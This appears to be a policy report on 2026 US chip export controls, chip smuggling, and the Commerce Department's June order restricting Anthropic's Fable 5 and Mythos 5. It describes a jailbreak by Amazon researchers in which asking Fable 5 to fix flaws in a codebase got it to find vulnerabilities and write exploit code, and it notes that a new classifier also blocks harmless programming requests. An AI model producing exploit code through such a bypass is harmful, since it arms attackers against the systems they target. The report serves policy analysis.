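In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asked policymakers to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and invest in American computing. The request is firmer than Altman's remarks of the previous summer, but the blueprint doesn't identify the loopholes.

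The best-known gap in the export controls was remote rental of chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces it to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia and use them from Beijing.

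On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, if they know that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined 12 million TPP (total processing performance), at one data center or across several that work as a unit. That is about 758 H100s, less than half the order that Anthropic had considered large enough to need review. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

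Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day.

Exporters also now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion to China more likely than usual. This grouping of countries by diversion risk resembles OpenAI's middle tier and the high-risk group in Anthropic's letter, although BIS didn't require the government-to-government agreements that Anthropic wanted. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*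 (Stan, 2026). Google and Microsoft can therefore expand in these countries more easily than under the Diffusion Rule's percentage limits, while local competitors have to apply for a license.

At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan they had never seen this happen before.

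In early December 2026, the main cases stood as follows:

| Sale | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200s to a company in Shanghai, for use in China | Case-by-case review under the January conditions |
| B200s to the same company | Presumption of denial |
| H200s to that company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| H200s to a Malaysian company for its own use | License required since November 19 |
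| H200s to an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia | No license if the exporter files reports, unless Chinese companies will use more than 12 million TPP |
| H200s to a Polish company | No license, with the same exception for Chinese users |

The first and third rows seem inconsistent, because a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting H200s in China, where American officials can hardly inspect them, than in Malaysia. The January rule covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau, so BIS left the older, stricter policy in place for Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere.

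### Nvidia's change of tone and the defense bill

In September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the China chip provisions in the next defense bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Two months later, as allegations about smuggled Nvidia chips brought Huang before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud providers to verify who is using its chips and where (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). It also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers.

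Senators from both parties questioned Huang on December 3 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that no company can stop smuggling alone and said Nvidia's job is to comply with whatever policy the government sets. He also said America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. That is close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought a year earlier. But he still wants the world's AI to run on American technology, and he did not endorse any particular bill or call for an end to sales to China.

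The table sets out the companies' positions. A dash means that a company has taken no prominent public stand.

| Company | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | H20 and H200 sales to China | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep and tighten | Against | For | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools |
| OpenAI | Keep the tiers, open the top one to more countries | Altman doubted that controls would work | – | Strengthen controls, close loopholes |
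| Google | Too heavy a burden on cloud providers | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Drop the caps on middle-tier countries | – | For | – |
| Meta | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | Against | For | Against | Lobbied against new limits, then offered to support some set by Congress |

Congress may soon test Nvidia's offer. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill for fiscal year 2027, while the Senate's version had reached only the Armed Services Committee. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) says the House bill of December 8 contains three measures on chips. It summarizes a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

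As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require a way to confirm an exported chip's location, which could expose a diverted shipment even after it had left the first buyer. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, which Anthropic also listed as a priority in its 2025 letter. Of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act would change the H200 policy most, because the president and BIS set that policy on their own, and the act would let Congress stop a sale that BIS was ready to license.

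## Do chip export controls do what developers say they do?

Anthropic has pressed harder than any other developer for chip controls. Its case rests on two testable claims, that controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have, and that this shortage keeps their models behind American ones. The first claim would be wrong if Chinese developers got enough chips anyway, by smuggling them, renting them abroad or making their own, and the second if they built equally good models with fewer chips. Anthropic also blames distillation for China's progress, and it repeated this charge in July 2026 while calling for tighter controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

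### Computing power on each side

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The measure ignores memory speed and software, so it can make a chip look more useful than it is.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organization Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI computing power has gone. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms. It projects a similar American advantage of six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington enforces its controls much more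 firmly.

China's own chips have not filled the gap. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful, as Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Its best available chip, the Ascend 910C, has about 60% of the H100's performance, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, and a chip close to the H200 isn't due until the end of 2027. Controls on chipmaking machines and a shortage of fast memory both limit Huawei's output. Epoch estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

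Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Software also widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Chinese developers therefore prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. They can train on Chinese chips, but it costs more.

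Many have rented Western chips instead. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud") reports an October estimate, taken from the South China Morning Post, that puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch's figures imply that China itself held about 2 million at the end of 2025, so renting adds perhaps 50% to that. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are on the commercial rental market. The October forecast predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, so it should be too high if BIS can enforce the rule.

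### How far behind the models are

Chinese language models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to an Epoch estimate that Time cites. This is consistent with CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and AISI's estimate of four to seven months for the best open-weight models on cyber tasks. AISI also found that the gap on cyber tasks had shrunk since 2025.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that Chinese developers' lag could grow to as much as nine months as they face both tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the forecast comes true, it will be hard to tell which measure caused the increase, because both took hold in the same few months.

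Chinese developers say that a lack of chips holds them back. At a conference in Beijing, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading startups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the top American developers within three to five years at less than 20%. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* attributes this mainly to the shortage of computing power. Developers could also use the shortage to excuse other weaknesses, but Moonshot reportedly expected its major releases to come half as often, or less, without overseas computing. That claim is more specific, and it fits what the researchers said. China could put extra chips to use quickly because it has enough electricity, the other large input. Time notes that the country has produced more energy than the United States since 2010.

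### How many chips get through

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China, and the top of the range more than half.

Epoch's researchers reached the number by two routes. On the export side, they listed alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, then adjusted for false or failed cases and for smuggling that nobody has caught. In simplified form:

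total smuggled = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share detected

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those chips reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling (Epoch's middle guess), the total smuggled to China is 564,000. With a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.4 million, and with 80% it would be 176,000. Epoch's full simulation for this route gives a middle figure of 530,000 and a similar range. Nobody knows the detection rate, and Epoch based its guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the range matters as much as the middle figure.

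The other method starts with sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000, following an approach from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. The rough agreement between Epoch's two methods is somewhat reassuring, but they are not independent because both count some of the same chips and use some of the same news reports.

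Smuggling may also show up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis finds a similar pattern on a larger scale. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, and the firm says that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, assuming each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

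Chinese and Taiwanese customs figures can differ even when a sale is legal. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so the figures don't match when a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia. The customs code for AI servers also covers ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues reply that the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. These prices are good evidence that many of the servers contained AI chips, but they don't show which ones needed a license and lacked it.

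Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the chips on Epoch's list of allegations.

| Case | H100-equivalents | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | About 141,000 | US indictment over $2.5 billion of servers; prosecutors state specifically that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 |
| Megaspeed | About 111,000 | News investigation and a criminal inquiry; the company denies wrongdoing |
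| Hao Global | 1,776 | A plea deal, under which the chips are believed to have reached China |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the employees sent servers to a company that could not store or use so many, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. An indictment is stronger evidence than a news report, though the defendants can still contest it. The plea deal is stronger still but covers less than 1% of the alleged total.

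The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been slow to act on such cases. Megaspeed, added in November 2026, was the first addition to the Entity List in 13 months, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. The November rule gives BIS more to police, because exporters now have to know who uses a data center as well as who owns it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity. BIS mentioned no extra staff or money when it announced the rule. Enforcement capacity matters because a license requirement that nobody checks mainly burdens honest exporters.

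### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's largest customers. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since it was founded in 2023, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The smuggling allegation is based on the missing chips, which number about 50,000. They could have gone to China, but Epoch considers it possible that none did.

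US investigators opened their inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). US and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. BIS took no public action against the company for more than a year after that.

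The case became a scandal in November 2026, when leaks revealed an undisclosed relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who are not related. Jensen Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board but had returned to the job by early December. On November 23 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that investigations remain open in the United States and Singapore.

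On December 1, two House committees questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. In his prepared statement, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang had acknowledged under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had reached China (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Committee Republicans added that he couldn't recall, or didn't know, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why the sales stopped.

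Senators followed with a public hearing on December 3. According to the transcript Hendrix published, the chairman, Tim Scott, called it the start of a "quest for facts", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. Members of both parties have conflated whether chips leaked with whether Nvidia is to blame, though the evidence that chips leaked is much stronger than the evidence against Nvidia.

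| Claim | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Some Nvidia chips reached China in breach of the controls | Established by a plea deal, and Huang now accepts that chips were diverted |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | Alleged; the blacklisting rule cites a "significant risk" and does not say that a diversion occurred |
| Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was diverting chips | Alleged; Huang denies it, and Nvidia says it never got a formal warning |
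| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | US officials suspect it, but public records do not establish it |
| BIS paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau | News reports say so; Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records |

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule's wording on risk, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) reviews the public record on Alice Huang. Scott has also asked Commerce for every letter BIS has sent since January 2025 telling a company that it needed a license for a particular customer. If none of them concerned Megaspeed, the government suspected the company for about two years without formally telling its supplier to stop selling to it. That would weaken the case against Nvidia but look worse for the controls,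 because BIS would not have used its simplest tool.

### Nvidia's case against the controls

Huang now says that "national security must set the boundaries" for Nvidia's sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). But his older argument, that strict controls push Chinese developers toward Huawei and reduce US sales and influence, doesn't depend on the outcome of the Megaspeed inquiry.

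There is evidence for the first part. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' official ratings, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia also lost sales. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the restriction.

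The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors controls, replies that Huawei can't make AI chips at scale because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines. It also expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. China's response to the H20 supports this expectation. When the Trump administration allowed sales of the chip again in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Huawei also rose to first place in large part because Nvidia was absent, and the market remains short of chips.

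Rhodium projects the American advantage in computing power in 2030 under two policies and two outcomes for China's chip industry, so its projections allow a rough test of Huang's argument.

| | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with China renting through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls, well enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

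If Huang is completely right that looser controls keep Chinese chipmaking weak and strict ones make it strong, the projected American advantage is fivefold under either policy. If the choice of policy affects Chinese chipmakers less than this, strict controls leave the United States with the larger advantage. Controls could therefore speed up China's chip industry without being counterproductive by 2030. However, the projections assume good enforcement, which the Megaspeed case gives little reason to expect, and a stronger Chinese industry would keep growing after 2030.

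They also leave out sales and influence, where Nvidia's case is better. Washington can threaten to cut off a country that depends on American chips. But the threat only works if a president is willing to carry it out, and in the meantime Chinese developers can train models on the chips they have bought. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* estimates that China could receive between 700,000 and 900,000 H200s under the January 2026 policy. That would be about twice Huawei's expected output for the year. The same analysis puts that output at 390,000 H200-equivalents, the average of estimates that CNAS collected.

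Huawei can also try to have its chips made abroad. Its Ascend 910C is believed to have been made illicitly at TSMC in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule narrows the ways a chip factory can accept orders from designers that BIS has not approved, which should make this harder to repeat.

### What DeepSeek was taken to show

In early 2025, many people read DeepSeek's R1 as proof that clever methods could make up for a shortage of chips. Some who favored keeping the US compute advantage also expected China to catch up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this would matter less than it seemed because the United States would still have far more chips for using AI across its economy and building the next models.

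By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek had not reached parity with V4 Pro. The eight-month gap CAISI found is close to the seven to ten months that Amodei had estimated for V3 nearly a year and a half earlier. The comparison is rough, because the two estimates use different methods and Amodei has a stake in the answer. Still, it suggests that DeepSeek's efficient methods let it keep pace with the frontier but not catch up. The result is equally a problem for supporters of the controls, because a policy that was steadily depriving DeepSeek of chips should have pushed it further back.

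The gap may have stayed steady for two reasons. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first controls allowed, so R1 appeared before the tighter limits had much effect. By the time those limits mattered, chip smuggling, chip rental and distillation were all helping Chinese developers.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls?

A large gap in computing power doesn't prove that export controls caused it, because Chinese developers also have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names both the controls and the lack of money as causes. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

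The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, provides figures that allow a rough separation. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Multiplying the two gives the gap in computing power:

4 × 1.6 = 6.4

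That is close to the six or seven times that Rhodium projects. Without the controls, the same spending would leave a fourfold gap. To turn a gap into a delay, one can ask how long it takes for better methods to make up the difference:

delay in months = 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

The table uses Amodei's fourfold yearly gain for training and, as a faster case, OpenAI's tenfold figure for using models.

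| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with controls | Delay without controls | Added by controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 7 months | 2 to 3 months |

This calculation is crude. It predicts a longer delay than the four to eight months that testers measure, probably because Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, and because American companies divide their chips among many competing projects. But Chinese companies might have spent much more if they could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely, so the controls may explain part of the spending gap too. A reasonable guess is that the controls have added a few months to the delay so far, but nobody has measured this directly.

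The claim about computing power holds up better than the claim about models. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, and the controls raise the price of each one, although a lack of money probably explains more of the shortage than the controls do. Their models trail, but by less than the shortage alone would predict. Smuggling has weakened the controls but has not cancelled their effect. If the sevenfold gap already counts smuggled chips, and those chips make up a third of China's total, stopping all smuggling would have widened the gap to about elevenfold.

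Supporters and critics of the controls disagree most about how much a delay of a few months matters. Rhodium traces the dispute to AI systems that could build their own successors without human help. Anthropic and its allies think such systems may be close and could give the leader a decisive advantage. If so, a short delay could decide who builds them first, and the chips that leaked through Southeast Asia matter much more than their price suggests. Huang treats such systems as another step in ordinary progress, in which case the controls achieve only a short delay at a considerable cost in sales.

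## What happened when security powers were applied to a developer?

The US government has tried to control exports of models as well as chips, first in the Diffusion Rule and then in a June 2026 letter that led Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. By then Anthropic was already in court fighting the Pentagon's February decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for export limits on some models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones, so the two disputes show how security powers can affect a company that wants the government to have them.

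### A license to export weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dealt mostly with chips. It also controlled the weights of closed models, but not open ones. According to an alert on the legal site JD Supra, a developer needed a license to send closed weights anywhere in the world if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more.

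BIS also tried to close some ways around the control. It covered certain weights made abroad, much as it covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) adds that BIS told American cloud companies to be wary when a foreign company's US subsidiary trains an advanced model on their servers and then takes the weights. Otherwise a foreign developer could have trained its model in the United States and taken the weights home.

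In March 2025, Anthropic asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" to keep adversaries from acquiring advanced models. It didn't specify which weights to restrict or which buyers to refuse. The four detailed proposals that followed were all about chips and enforcement.

The control on weights never had much practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would drop the rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the entry for model weights nevertheless stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026. Enforcing it in June 2026 would not have helped Commerce cut off Anthropic's customers, because people who use a model online never receive its weights.

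### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Freifeld and Shepardson cite a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

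Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before the company exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order would cover a German engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's offices as well as a customer in Berlin.

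Commerce gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no published rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never sent one this broad.

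The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Military intelligence.** BIS can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Emerging technology.** Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before.

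The first ground fits the order poorly, since it concerns a short list of countries and the order covered every foreigner. On the second, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had and whether he had held other companies' models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

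Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review. He said none was required because "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer explains the procedure for the letter, but not whether Commerce could skip the separate process for emerging technologies.

### When is using a model an export?

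Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's servers, so people can use it over the internet without the weights leaving those servers. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that Lutnick's letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call the last a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to the person's home country.

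A deemed export requires a "release" of controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of a model probably isn't a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself, and Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code. The BIS opinions that had left remote chip rental uncontrolled support the same conclusion.

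The export rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of an ordinary program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to something like the source code. Commerce could argue that giving access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because a rival can recover much of the model through distillation. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese developers would support that argument. But if the risk of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a program a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

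Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another theory. Some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology, and Anthropic does send those to users. That theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify shutting foreigners out of the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.

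Congress has apparently assumed that BIS needs new authority over remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would provide it. When BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers that November, it required a license for shipping the chips, so it did not have to classify the remote use itself as an export.

A court might have settled the question. On June 23 Legion, a legal software company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued to overturn the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports Legion's claim that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the lawsuit was no longer urgent. Judging by the published arguments, Commerce had fairly good grounds for controlling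 the weights, including foreign employees' access to them, but weak grounds for cutting off ordinary users.

### How serious was the flaw?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

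David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It adds that the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor and already known.

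Freifeld and Shepardson's source said the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had less than a day to respond before the letter arrived. The House members asked how much time had passed between the first contact and the letter.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same exploit. This weakens the government's stated reason, because keeping the ability the jailbreak unlocked from Chinese military intelligence achieves little if a Chinese company's model already has it. Anthropic ran the tests and had the most to gain from them, but more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, supported its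 position.

The government's concern could have been broader than the flaws described in the report. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who saw one bypass within three days of release might reasonably have feared a worse one. Mayer Brown finds some support in the public record for the view that foreign military intelligence would want these models.

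The two sides had no common standard for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix flaws in code is an obvious thing to try.

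Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call, after The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said Commerce had evaluated the risks, and that this was CAISI's job, not BIS's. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if CAISI ran its tests after the order, or if officials thought even very strong safeguards weren't enough for this model. Publishing CAISI's assessment would help settle the question.

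### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could name its users. Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and it went back online the next day.

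Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often when customers are doing ordinary programming.

Lutnick wrote in his June 30 letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for government research.

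Most of these commitments resemble what Anthropic had been advocating for every developer, and it might have made them anyway. But it made them while its newest product was under export control, and Lutnick tied them to a threat in his letter. This differs considerably from the voluntary cooperation described in Trump's order of June 2. Kessler made the link explicit in July, when he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers don't follow the order's process.

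### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Commerce thought Anthropic's restrictions on its models were too weak, but the Pentagon objected that they were too strict. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The government refused any such limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it considers a danger to its systems.

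Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. In mid-November the September ruling still stood, so Anthropic remained subject to the second designation.

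The majority's reasoning could affect other developers. The military has good reason to worry that a supplier with control of a model might weaken it in the middle of a conflict. But OpenAI and Google also keep the weights of their strongest models private and could change them, so the argument applies to them unless the government has some further reason to distrust Anthropic. The argument also conflicts with the case for protecting weights, which rests on the assumption that a model is safest when its developer alone controls it. The Pentagon could depend less on suppliers by holding its own copies, but then thieves would have more copies to target.

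Some observers suspect that the June order continued this quarrel. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills. But the order came from a different department, followed a specific report from Amazon, and lasted less than three weeks. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month. A court has found retaliation in the Pentagon case, but the public evidence doesn't establish it in the export case.

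### How the other companies acted

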